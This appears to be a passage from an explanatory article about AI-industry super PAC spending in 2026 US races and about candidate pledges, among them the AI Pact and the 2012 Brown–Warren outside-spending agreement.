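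Candidates cannot refuse independent spending. In 2026 a Leading the Future affiliate reported spending $275,555 to support Representative Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat. Her spokesperson said she had not sought the group's endorsement. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future — then backtracked* reports that after the publication asked the group for comment, Hoyle softened her position and said she refused to ignore industry.

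More than 15 candidates signed the AI Pact, a set of five promises on regulating AI and data centers, according to a WIRED report carried by Fast Feed. The pact commits them to policies but doesn't require them to refuse money. One signer, the independent Dan Osborn, lost Nebraska's Senate race to Pete Ricketts, whom Public First had supported.

One older pledge did cover super PACs. In the 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that whenever an outside group advertised for one of them, that candidate's campaign would give half the cost of the ads to a charity of the opponent's choice. Outside groups mostly stayed off television. The agreement worked because there were only two candidates, so it was clear which one an attack would help. In a crowded primary like the one Bores lost, it would have been unclear which candidate owed the money.
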